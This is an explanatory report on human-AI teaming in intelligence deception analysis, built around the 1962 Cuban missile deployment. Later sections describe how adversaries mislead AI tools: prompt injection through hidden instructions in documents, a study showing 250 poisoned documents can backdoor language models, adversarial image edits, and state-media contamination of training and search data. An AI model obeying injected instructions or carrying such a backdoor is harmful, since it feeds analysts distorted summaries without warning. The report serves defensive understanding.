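# Human-AI teaming for deception analysis in intelligence work

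## What is deception analysis, and where does AI come into it?

In deception analysis, intelligence analysts judge whether an adversary is hiding the truth or planting falsehoods in the information they see, and why. All-source analysts do much of this work, combining photographs, intercepted messages, agents' reports, newspapers and any other available information into one assessment. Machines have long helped them collect and sort this material, and analysts now also use AI to label images, translate, rank reports and draft summaries. An adversary who knows this can try to mislead the software as well as the person reading its output.

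Intelligence services usually call this subject "denial and deception". *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) explains how US agencies use the two words. Denial is anything that blocks or weakens the other side's collection, such as camouflage or radio silence. Deception is feeding information into the other side's intelligence channels, or into public ones, to influence what analysts conclude or what their readers believe. Bruce's definition of deception covers information that is "true but tailored" as well as false information.

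### Cuba, 1962

In the spring of 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 145 kilometres from the United States. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reconstructed the operation from declassified American, Russian and Cuban accounts.

The Soviet government told one false story to its own troops and another to American officials. The General Staff named the operation ANADYR, after a river and a bomber base in the Soviet far north. It told the troops they were going somewhere cold and issued them skis and felt boots. The Soviets wanted the Americans to believe that their ships were bringing Cuba farm machinery and weapons that could only defend the island. Khrushchev needed the Americans to believe this until November, when he planned to visit Cuba and reveal the treaty behind the deployment.

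Between 4 and 7 September, Soviet Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin passed the cover story to Washington through assurances to Robert Kennedy, to the president's special counsel and to the US ambassador at the United Nations. On 11 September the news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union neither needed nor intended to put offensive nuclear weapons in Cuba. Ships' captains declared false destinations (often Conakry, in Guinea) and understated their tonnage, while Radio Moscow talked about wheat and fertiliser. Crews unloaded anything that looked like farm equipment during the day and the weapons at night.

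The planners also leaked accurate reports of the deployment through Cuban émigré groups in Miami, which the CIA did not consider credible. In late September, Cuban authorities let through some 17,000 intercepted letters that mentioned the Soviet troops and missiles, and the CIA ignored those too, as Havana had expected. The only source for all this is one former Cuban intelligence officer, and Hansen warns that none of the officer's colleagues had published an account. If the account is right, it is a clear example of true but tailored information, because the planners chose a messenger they expected the CIA to disbelieve.

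The Soviets also hid much of the deployment, besides telling false stories about it. From May to October, officers carried every message about it by hand because the planners did not trust even coded radio. Crews put metal sheets around crated missiles to defeat infrared photography. By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times the American estimate.

The story worked partly because it fitted what the Americans already thought. On 19 September the US agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, on the Cuban build-up. The drafters concluded that Moscow wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, and that basing medium-range missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice. They even counted the Soviet statement of 11 September among the things likely to secure Castro's position. Kent, who chaired the board responsible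 for the estimate, defended its reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that Soviet leaders had been cautious throughout the Cold War and must have known how Americans felt about Cuba, so basing missiles there looked close to suicidal. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. *Piercing the Veil of Darkness* (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023) cites an old CIA maxim, Magruder's principle, which holds that it is generally easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it.

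The first missiles had by then been in Cuba for eleven days. The drafters were forecasting, with care, something that had already happened.

Aerial photographs could have exposed the plan sooner. The CIA's U-2 spy planes had been crossing the whole of Cuba twice a month, and *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) explains why those flights stopped. On 29 August a U-2 photographed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles of the type that had brought down another U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. On 10 September senior officials, fearing an international incident, replaced the month's remaining long overflight with four short missions that stayed offshore or briefly crossed central and eastern Cuba. Recognisable missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in the west, a week later. Nobody photographed the area for 45 days, until Major Richard Heyser took 928 pictures in six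 minutes on 14 October.

There were weaker clues. American eavesdroppers had noticed Soviet ships declaring false ports and less cargo than they could hold. An agent's report dated 7 September described secret work near San Cristóbal, and two refugee reports described large missiles heading west from Havana. Kent later accepted a count of eight items, out of a thousand or more, that pointed to offensive weapons. He thought that two or three of the eight should have "stopped the clock", but that none of those had arrived by 19 September.

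These writers disagree about what went wrong. Hansen thinks that a trained, deception-aware staff could have found the missiles long before Heyser's flight. Kent thinks that the same kind of evidence would lead to the same mistake again. Holland thinks that the failure to collect mattered more than the failure to predict, and he is probably right, since the photographs settled in a day a question that reasoning about Soviet caution could not. Analysis still mattered, because the agent's report determined where the aircraft looked. Keeley (2022) likewise stresses that human sources pointed to missiles before photographs confirmed them. Kent's article is uncomfortable because it describes so well the habits of mind that ruin estimates. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from it that awareness of mental traps is not enough.

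### Lies, fakes and plans

People use "detecting deception" for at least three different jobs, and skill at one may be little help with the others.

Spotting a lie in a statement means judging whether the speaker believes what he says. This method only works on a speaker who knows the truth, and a state can pass a false story through people who sincerely believe it. An analyst could have studied Dobrynin's words and manner, but in 1964 Kent was still guessing how much Moscow had told Dobrynin, its ambassador. Soviet captains learned their destination from a sealed envelope that they opened in the Atlantic, and one Soviet general in Cuba had to ask why his men had winter clothing.

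Spotting fabricated media means judging whether a picture, recording or document is what it appears to be. During the recent dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland, AI-generated videos made to look like reports from trusted news outlets falsely claimed, among other things, that Ukraine had secretly agreed to send soldiers to the island. Forensic software can sometimes detect such fakes. It would not have helped in 1990, when the Libyan government staged a fire at its Rabta chemical weapons plant with painted scorch marks, burning tyres and ambulances, because the images of the scene were presumably authentic. Bruce recounts that US intelligence at first reported the fire as real, until a newly trained analyst overturned the finding by scoring the evidence against rival explanations, a method called analysis of competing hypotheses.

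To infer a state's deception plan from many sources, an analyst has to work out what the adversary wants believed, through which channels, and why. John McCone, the director of the CIA, tried this in August 1962. He started with motive, reasoning that the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles and would look for a way to catch up. When anti-aircraft missiles appeared in Cuba, he inferred that they were meant to block U-2 surveillance. He correctly concluded that nuclear missiles would follow, though Holland notes that Moscow had sent the anti-aircraft missiles to ward off an air attack. It is not obvious how to grade an analysis that reaches the right conclusion partly through a wrong inference.

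Most experiments on people working with AI study false statements or fabricated media. Researchers can assemble true and false statements, or doctor half a set of photographs, and know which are which. They can't repeat a historical case such as Cuba under controlled conditions. The participants are also often members of the public rather than analysts. These experiments probably help explain how an analyst treats a tool's verdict on a single document or image, but they are much less useful for understanding how an analyst interprets a hostile government's actions.

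### One report and the tools that would now touch it

The agent's report from San Cristóbal is useful to follow because Holland traced it from the agent to the aircraft.

It began as a message in secret writing from a Cuban observer agent, the lowest rank of source. At the collection stage, AI now does much of the first reading. Translation software would turn the Spanish into English, and object recognition would scan the imagery. Engineers train an object recognition model on labelled pictures, the model scores possible objects in each new picture, and the display shows those scoring above a threshold that someone has chosen. In Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts*, AI has tagged images with place and time and identified the tanks, drones and aircraft in them so that analysts can search for what they need. A defence contractor sponsored that article, and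 it contains no error rates. An assessment that draws on such labels or translations is AI-enriched intelligence, meaning intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI.

The next step was triage, deciding which reports deserved attention. At Opa-Locka, Florida, CIA officers screened a flood of reports from Cuba. Many were absurd (lurking Mongolians, Chinese troops), and these discredited the rest. Kent admits that what happens to a document depends partly on who happens to handle it first. Ranking software takes over some of that first reader's role. *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (National Academies, 2019) outlined a recommender system that would learn from analysts' own searches and ratings and bring them relevant material without being asked. A system trained on Cuba analysts' ratings in August 1962 would probably have ranked refugee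 reports near the bottom. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, has described a future in which AI agents triage the overnight intelligence before officers start work.

In source checking, analysts ask whether the source could have seen what he reports and whether he has been right before. By late August 1962, the CIA was also keeping raw reports on the build-up in Cuba out of its community-wide publications unless photo interpreters had corroborated them. The raw reports still circulated, but after 10 September no aircraft was photographing western Cuba, so a report from San Cristóbal could not meet this standard. For pictures, recordings and documents, AI now offers authenticity scoring, in which a classifier estimates how likely it is that a file is synthetic or altered. The score does not show whether a genuine photograph is of a staged fire. Analysts also have to check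 the tool itself, including who trained it and on what data, because an adversary can make its output wrong by shaping its inputs or training data. This report calls a tool compromised in this way a deceived tool.

The San Cristóbal report became useful when CIA officers compared the agent's coordinates with the two refugee reports and marked a trapezoid on the map. They asked a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency to request the flight because they feared the White House would discount anything with only the CIA's name on it. Software can speed up this kind of comparison. Anomaly detection works out what is normal for a place or a shipping route and flags departures from it, so it should catch a ship whose declared tonnage is far below its capacity. Bruce describes how Air Force analysts in the early 1980s looked for anomalies by comparing ten years of imagery, and exposed underground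 command bunkers near Moscow that the Soviets had disguised as research facilities.

Assessment is the written judgement. Language models can summarise the evidence and draft the text, and the National Academies imagined a system that would prepare a draft once the analyst had chosen a working hypothesis. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and an Australian partner, found that managers in both countries had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. The CIA, however, had already deployed a chatbot. The US agencies' Annual Threat Assessment for 2026 says AI helps analysts make sense of immense datasets, but that such applications need careful human engineering before broad deployment.

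In deception analysis, summarising is the most worrying step. An accurate summary of the thousand Cuban reports would have described mostly noise, and the eight that mattered would have been lost. Reading the reports faster would not have sent an aircraft over San Cristóbal either.

### The vocabulary of error

Human-machine teaming means dividing and coordinating work between people and technology, usually AI, so that each does what it does best. For example, software compares ten years of satellite images to find new construction, and an analyst decides what it is for. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) expects more from this arrangement than from any other use of AI in analysis.

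Human-AI teaming can fail in a few ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, without enough checking, as when an analyst skips an image because the software hasn't marked anything in it. Over-reliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, as when the software labels a crated missile "agricultural equipment" and the analyst records that label. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output when it is right, as when an analyst dismisses a correct "missile transporter" label because last month's estimate ruled missiles out. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct labels and rejecting wrong ones, which is hard because the analyst rarely knows at the time whether a label is correct.

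A miss is deception judged genuine, such as the first reports of the Rabta fire. A false alarm is genuine material judged deceptive, such as an honest defector mistaken for a plant. Services can overcorrect from one to the other. Bruce describes how James Angleton, the CIA's chief of counterintelligence until 1974, saw Soviet deception nearly everywhere, and the operations officers who lived through his tenure resisted any talk of strategic deception for years afterwards. The leaked émigré reports fit neither category well, because their content was true but their purpose was to deceive. An experiment that sorts every item into "genuine" or "deceptive" cannot account for such reports.

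Truth bias is the human tendency to judge statements as honest more often than the evidence warrants. For example, someone with no particular reason to doubt an ambassador's assurance will tend to accept it. Regens and Vandepeer cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's related argument that people accept information in the act of understanding it, and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Gilbert's claim is about people in general, and professionals do not always share the public's bias. The officers at Opa-Locka were too ready to disbelieve refugees, and the Cuban planners seem to have counted on this.

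The base rate is the share of the examined material that is deceptive. If 10 of 1,000 reports are planted, the base rate is 1%. This rate strongly affects how likely a warning is to be correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. It would flag 9 of the 10 planted reports and 99 of the 990 genuine ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. If half of the 1,000 reports were planted, nine in ten of the same detector's flags would be correct. An analyst rarely knows the base rate, and the adversary can change it.

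### What silence means

When a tool finds nothing, the analyst still has to interpret that result. There may be nothing there, no sensor may have covered the area, the adversary may have hidden the object from the sensor, or the object may have been in the image but scored just below the tool's detection threshold.

When a search for a missile site finds nothing, how much an analyst should lower the probability that the site exists depends on how likely the search was to find it. If p is the initial probability that the site exists, d is the chance that the search would find it if it did, and false sightings are ignored, the probability after an empty search is p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]. Starting from 10%, an empty search lowers the probability to about 1% if the method detects nine sites in ten, but only to about 9% if it detects one in ten. Successful denial pushes d towards zero,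 so finding nothing provides almost no information, however thorough the search looked.

Washington made this mistake in 1962. A U-2 photograph taken on 29 August, now in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery*, shows no construction at San Cristóbal, which was accurate that day but out of date within three weeks. The short missions that followed also found no offensive missiles. Holland reports that their pictures were used to rebut the administration's critics in Congress, even though the flights had avoided the part of the island where the missiles were. An AI display that reads "no launchers detected" invites the same mistake unless it also shows which areas the sensors covered, when, and how often the model misses a launcher under a tarpaulin.

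The opposite mistake, roughly Angleton's, is to treat silence as proof of clever hiding, a belief that no evidence can correct. Kent objected to estimating the worst every time because readers either stop listening or panic. It is more useful to ask what hiding something would require, because that can be visible when the hidden thing is not. At Mariel the Soviets built a large cinder-block wall around the unloading area, and residents within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. An observer could have reported both without seeing a missile.

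## How can an adversary deceive the AI tools that analysts use?

An adversary can deceive an AI tool by changing the scene in front of its sensors, altering the files it reads, corrupting its training data, or planting false material in the sources it searches. None of these requires breaking into an intelligence agency's computers, because the tools take in material from outside, and some of that material comes from the adversary.

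An adversary often uses the tool only as a channel for deceiving the person who relies on it. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) summarises US military doctrine, which aims deception at the enemy commander and treats the enemy's surveillance as a way to get the deceptive story to that commander. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also plans to attack the AI itself. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, November 2025) describes a PLA approach called "counter-AI warfare", which includes misleading data, inputs that exploit weaknesses in algorithms, and attacks on computing power.

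### Decoys and staged scenes

An object recognition model relies only on the shapes, textures and heat patterns in its training pictures, so it labels a rubber gun "artillery" if the gun reproduces enough of them. The score beside the label measures resemblance to those pictures. A well-made decoy can score as high as a real gun, and the analyst then sees nothing unusual on the display. Camouflage pushes the score below the display threshold, so the analyst sees no label at all. Staged activity may deceive the analyst even when the label is correct. A model that recognises burning buildings would have correctly labelled the staged fire at Rabta.

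Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which decoys misled AI-assisted targeting. In darkness, the Blue force fired on what it took to be the Red force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook the fakes for real targets, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them.

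This account relies on an explanation from the commander who ran the ruse. Defense One gives no date for the exercise, no outside confirmation and no record of what Blue's software labelled as a gun. The decoys might have fooled human observers in the dark just as well.

The PLA's intentions are better documented. Its newspaper, PLA Daily, has recommended coatings and emitters that copy another vehicle's radar, heat and visual signatures, and its engine vibration. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and pilots had to tell them apart. One Chinese company advertises inflatable, full-scale radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Doctrine and advertisements are weak evidence that any of this works against a foreign intelligence service.

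In December 2024, before an attack near Lyptsi in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, Ukrainian drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines. The speakers played recorded Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. Dozens of ground robots, with drones overhead, then attacked where the Russians were not expecting it and took a section of trench without any person crossing the line. Ryan and Singer's account does not establish how much the voices contributed, or whether the Russians ran the sound through any software. An audio classifier would presumably have correctly labelled the recordings as human speech. The attack is good evidence that armies still use cheap decoys, but it only suggests that such decoys could deceive AI tools.

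An analyst can try to catch a decoy by looking for features of the real equipment that its makers failed to fake. A rubber gun has no crew to feed and leaves no heavy tracks, and a heat sensor may show cold rubber where a camera shows what looks like steel. But PLA writers recommend faking several signatures at once, so agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence than it seems. Weeks of supply traffic are harder to fake than one night's heat pattern, so a site's history is probably a better guide than a high score on a single image.

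### Altered images and hidden instructions

An adversary may be able to deceive an image classifier by altering the image file, even if they cannot change the scene it shows. The classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and combines them into a score. When a million small contributions make up that score, changes too faint for a person to notice can add up and push it past the threshold between "launcher" and "lorry", so the analyst sees a normal-looking picture with the wrong label.

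Defense One cites a 2024 study in which PLA researchers list among their techniques attacks that faintly alter an image so that an AI tool mislabels it. The study is not evidence that anyone has used these attacks on an intelligence service. The adversary has to get the altered file into the analyst's collection, which is much easier with a photograph posted online than with one from the analyst's own satellite. The obvious warning sign is a label that contradicts what the analyst sees in the picture. Running a resized or cropped copy through the tool can also help expose an attack, because faint alterations often don't survive the change.

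An adversary can deceive AI tools more easily through text. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the document it is summarising as one continuous text, and uses all of it to predict what comes next. If the document contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may act on it. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Engineers solved the older problem by making the database treat such text strictly as data. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because inside the model there is no difference between data and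 instructions. In the article's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

A planted document could do the same to a tool that summarises captured papers or foreign websites. The analyst would see a fluent summary with a paragraph missing or the wrong emphasis, and no error message.

David C advises limiting the damage, since no product can block every attack. A model that reads material from an outsider should have no more power than the outsider would get, so one that reads emails from strangers should not be able to operate privileged tools. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because an attacker can always reword. Logs may expose an attacker who is still practising, for example through a run of failed requests. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining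 risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong choice. The article gives no attack rates, but its argument from how the models work is a good reason to expect the problem to last.

Restricting what a model can do protects a bank better than it protects an analyst. A permission rule can stop a model from making an unauthorised payment, but analysts worry about misleading summaries, which a model can write without special permission. The most reliable check is to read the original document, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

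### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an adversary gets harmful examples into a model's training data, and the model learns from them. Some poisoning attacks create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they usually miss the backdoor.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The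 training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The pattern held when the team fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result may matter more to an intelligence agency, which could well fine-tune a purchased model on its own reporting, some of which adversaries will have written.

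Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to a deceiver, who would rather have a model that misses one type of missile or relies on one bad source. Souly and colleagues did not test anything that subtle, or whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. When they gave another model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their experiment shows that poisoning takes far less material than researchers had assumed, but they did not plant a chosen false belief. Defenders can also respond after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents, by filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors.

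A government can influence training data without hiding anything, by controlling its own press. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports six studies of this influence. Waight and colleagues found that language models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They call this result correlational, so they also traced in detail how state media control affects models' answers in the case of China. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, cite Waight and colleagues' finding that almost a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used open training set overlapped substantially with the wording of state-coordinated media.

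The problem can be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, estimates that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. An analyst who asks about Xinjiang in Uyghur may therefore be using a model that learnt nearly a fifth of its Uyghur from state media. The reply can present one government's phrasing as neutral description without the analyst noticing. Asking the same question in a second language can expose the slant, but a difference between the answers does not show which is wrong.

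Some developers filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed EU-sanctioned web domains, including the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's and the remaining text can look like a consensus. This filtering has a drawback for intelligence work, because an analyst who studies Russian propaganda may need a tool that recognises it.

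### Planted sources

The Pravda network also affects tools that search the web while they answer. These tools fetch pages that match the question, and the model writes a reply from them. A page can match the question closely and still be false, so an adversary can get a false claim into answers without waiting for anyone to train a new model. The analyst then sees a confident reply with citations.

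In March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported an alarming early figure: ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin falsehoods to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each question several times from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and for not publishing its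 full list of questions. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* partly addresses the last point by offering to share test questions with researchers on request.

The two teams also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard thinks Moscow is deliberately "grooming" the models by flooding the web. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search returns whatever is left. Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and 20 were responses to questions about stories on biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that appeared only on Pravda sites.

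This should reassure analysts less than the public, because analysts often ask narrow questions about places that the mainstream press ignores, and these failures clustered around such questions. The dispute over causes also matters less in deception analysis, because an adversary can pick a subject that nobody else covers and write the only pages on it. A chatbot's answer can mislead even when it does not endorse an adversary's claim. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting its story, about a third presented the story as one side of "conflicting reports".

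*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reported similar results for a larger set of false claims. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods and put them to six chatbots in mid-July. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about the public, but analysts normally ask rare questions.

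When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. An analyst who opened the citation on the publisher's own site would find both kinds of error.

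The language of the question also matters. Lin and Blachez, also of NewsGuard, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. In reply to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. They did worse on claims about Taiwan (35%) than on claims about the West (20%), probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. Copilot supported one claim with an article from AmigoNews.net, one of a group of 13 fake news sites run by employees of Chinese state media, according to the French government's watchdog Viginum. Ten claims is a small sample, and three of the chatbots did worse in English. The list of tools also includes Gemini 2.0, an older version than the one Alyukov and colleagues had tested fifteen months earlier.

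*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) provides similar evidence by a different method, counting which outlets AI systems cite. Overall, it found no preference for state media after accounting for the outlets' traffic. But among citations of a country's own outlets, state-controlled media made up 16.7% when the question was in the national language and 6.0% when it was in English. Analysts who ask about politically sensitive subjects in the local language may get worse answers, though those with good language skills might expect better ones.

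Fake social media accounts make a planted story look popular. A tool that summarises online discussion may count a hundred posts from one office as a hundred separate observations, and the analyst then sees a trend. All 15 falsehoods in the NPR test had spread on social media as well as on websites, but the test did not measure how much fake accounts contributed. Accounts that all appeared in the same week, or that repeat each other's wording, would be a warning sign, although generative AI has made it easy to vary the wording.

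Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest defence, but it can miss most propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the marked pages because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the content did better, and the best had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Smaller models often flagged pages that only discussed a narrative without supporting it. Analysts still have to trace a claim to whoever published it first and count ten sites with the same origin as one source.

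### Ranking systems that learn from analysts

Some tools also learn from the people who use them. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines recommender systems like the one the National Academies outlined. Software cannot measure whether a report is valuable, so designers usually substitute something it can measure, such as clicks or ratings. If analysts prefer reports that fit what they already believe, the system ranks similar reports higher. The analysts then read more of them, grow more confident, and click on such reports even more often. One analyst's clicks can also raise a report on a colleague's list, so a whole office may end up reading the same reports.

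Stray thinks a second loop, through collection, is slower but perhaps more serious. Analysts help decide what their service collects next. He cites Paul Pillar, a former US intelligence officer, who compared the search for Iraqi weapons before 2003 to a field with too many rocks to turn over. If officers keep turning over the same rocks, the reports pile up, and that part of the field starts to look like the centre of the problem.

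Stray's argument is conceptual, and he ran no experiment. He cites simulations in which recommenders narrow what people read, but these typically assume that people come to prefer what they have already seen. When researchers paid people to stay off social media, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others.

An adversary could exploit the problem Stray describes, although he does not discuss adversaries. NATO's deception doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, follows Magruder's principle and advises planners to reinforce what the target already believes. A deceiver who follows this advice sends reports that analysts expect. A system trained on the analysts' clicks would rank those reports above contradictory ones. In 1962 the second loop might then have sent the aircraft somewhere other than San Cristóbal. The deceiver would not need access to the system, or even to know that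 it existed. This is an inference from two separate lines of work, not a known attack.

Analysts would find this bias hard to notice, because every report on the list might be authentic and growing confidence feels much like learning. Stray therefore doubts that adjustable settings are enough, as people have to detect a bias before they can correct it. He suggests that analysts could ask the system for evidence against their current view. His main remedy is to measure quality without relying on clicks. People would rate a sample of the system's output against the formal US standards for analysis, and engineers would use the ratings to monitor or retrain the system. Such ratings are expensive and therefore scarce. Stray also concedes that they can make a system only as unbiased as a careful human analyst, and the Cuba estimate was wrong even though careful analysts wrote it.

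## Do people and AI detect deception better together than apart?

In the main experiments on lie detection, people and software together did no better than the software alone, and usually did worse. People are bad at telling lies from honest statements, and software that reads the same statements is somewhat better. The argument for combining them is that software can pick up patterns across thousands of texts and a person can notice that a story makes no sense.

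### People on their own

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, asked online participants to read short statements about other people's plans for the coming week and judge which were lies. Participants were right 50% of the time. They showed a strong truth bias, recognising 78% of the honest statements but only 24% of the lies.

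Truth bias explains why the errors were so lopsided, but not why the judges did so badly overall. Someone can be too trusting and still find lies slightly less believable than honest statements. Researchers measure this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge will rate a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The judges scored 0.52, so making them more suspicious would barely have improved their accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that the differences between lies and truths are small, and that people often look for the wrong ones.

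Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, cite reviews in which professionals also often performed no better than chance. But an all-source analyst can check a statement against other sources, a large advantage over the people in these experiments, who had only the statement.

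### What software can do with the same statements

A lie-detection classifier typically learns from statements that researchers have labelled true or false. Software turns each statement into numbers, for example by counting different kinds of word. Kleinberg and Verschuere report that earlier systems were between 64% and 80% accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues later combined the results of 3,653 classifiers on 97 datasets, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. People who score statements by hand, using checklists of features such as the amount of detail, are about 70% accurate. Because these results are similar, Loconte's team suspects that neither people nor software can exceed 70% to 75% accuracy from words alone.

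Even the 74% figure is probably too high. Only 12% of the studies in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and about 42% used fake reviews. In the most popular collection of fake reviews, the genuine hotel reviews came from TripAdvisor, while paid online workers who had never visited the hotels wrote the fake ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising whether a reviewer had visited the hotel, without detecting deception.

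Classifiers also transfer badly to new material. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset, though they tested only 24% of the classifiers this way. In some studies performance fell to chance when the subject changed, such as when a model trained on deceptive opinions had to detect lies about intentions. These failures should worry an intelligence service more than the average drop, because it is unlikely to have thousands of a hostile government's statements reliably labeled as lies or truths and would have to use a classifier trained on something else.

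A state's cover story is also likely to be mostly true, because the true parts survive checking. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reports tests on this kind of account, in which people embedded lies in otherwise honest stories. The best model, a language model trained further on such accounts, reached 64%. An existing deception model, used without retraining, reached 56%.

Large language models haven't clearly improved deception detection. In the 2026 meta-analysis they did 1.2 points worse than simpler statistical models, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without further training. Smaller language models trained for the task did 3.5 points better than the statistical ones. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that language models given simple prompts have a truth bias, meaning they tend to judge statements true, and that larger models such as GPT-4o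 weren't notably more accurate. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), researchers gave language models various psychological theories of deception to apply, and overall accuracy was 54.6%. The choice of theory affected how often the models judged statements true (88% with one theory, 32% with another) far more than it affected accuracy, which stayed between 51% and 59%. These results don't establish what the newest models could do, especially since the meta-analysis covers only work found by March 2025.

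People can also easily fool detection software by rewording their statements. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people who edited deceptive statements to get them past a classifier succeeded about half the time.

### Letting people overrule the software

Kleinberg and Verschuere tested whether human judgement could improve a classifier's detection of lies. They collected 1,640 statements about the writers' most significant non-work activity of the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Honest writers described their own plans, while liars had to present somebody else's plan as their own. They trained the classifier on 1,313 of the statements, using counts of words in 93 categories, and it correctly classified about 69% of the other 327.

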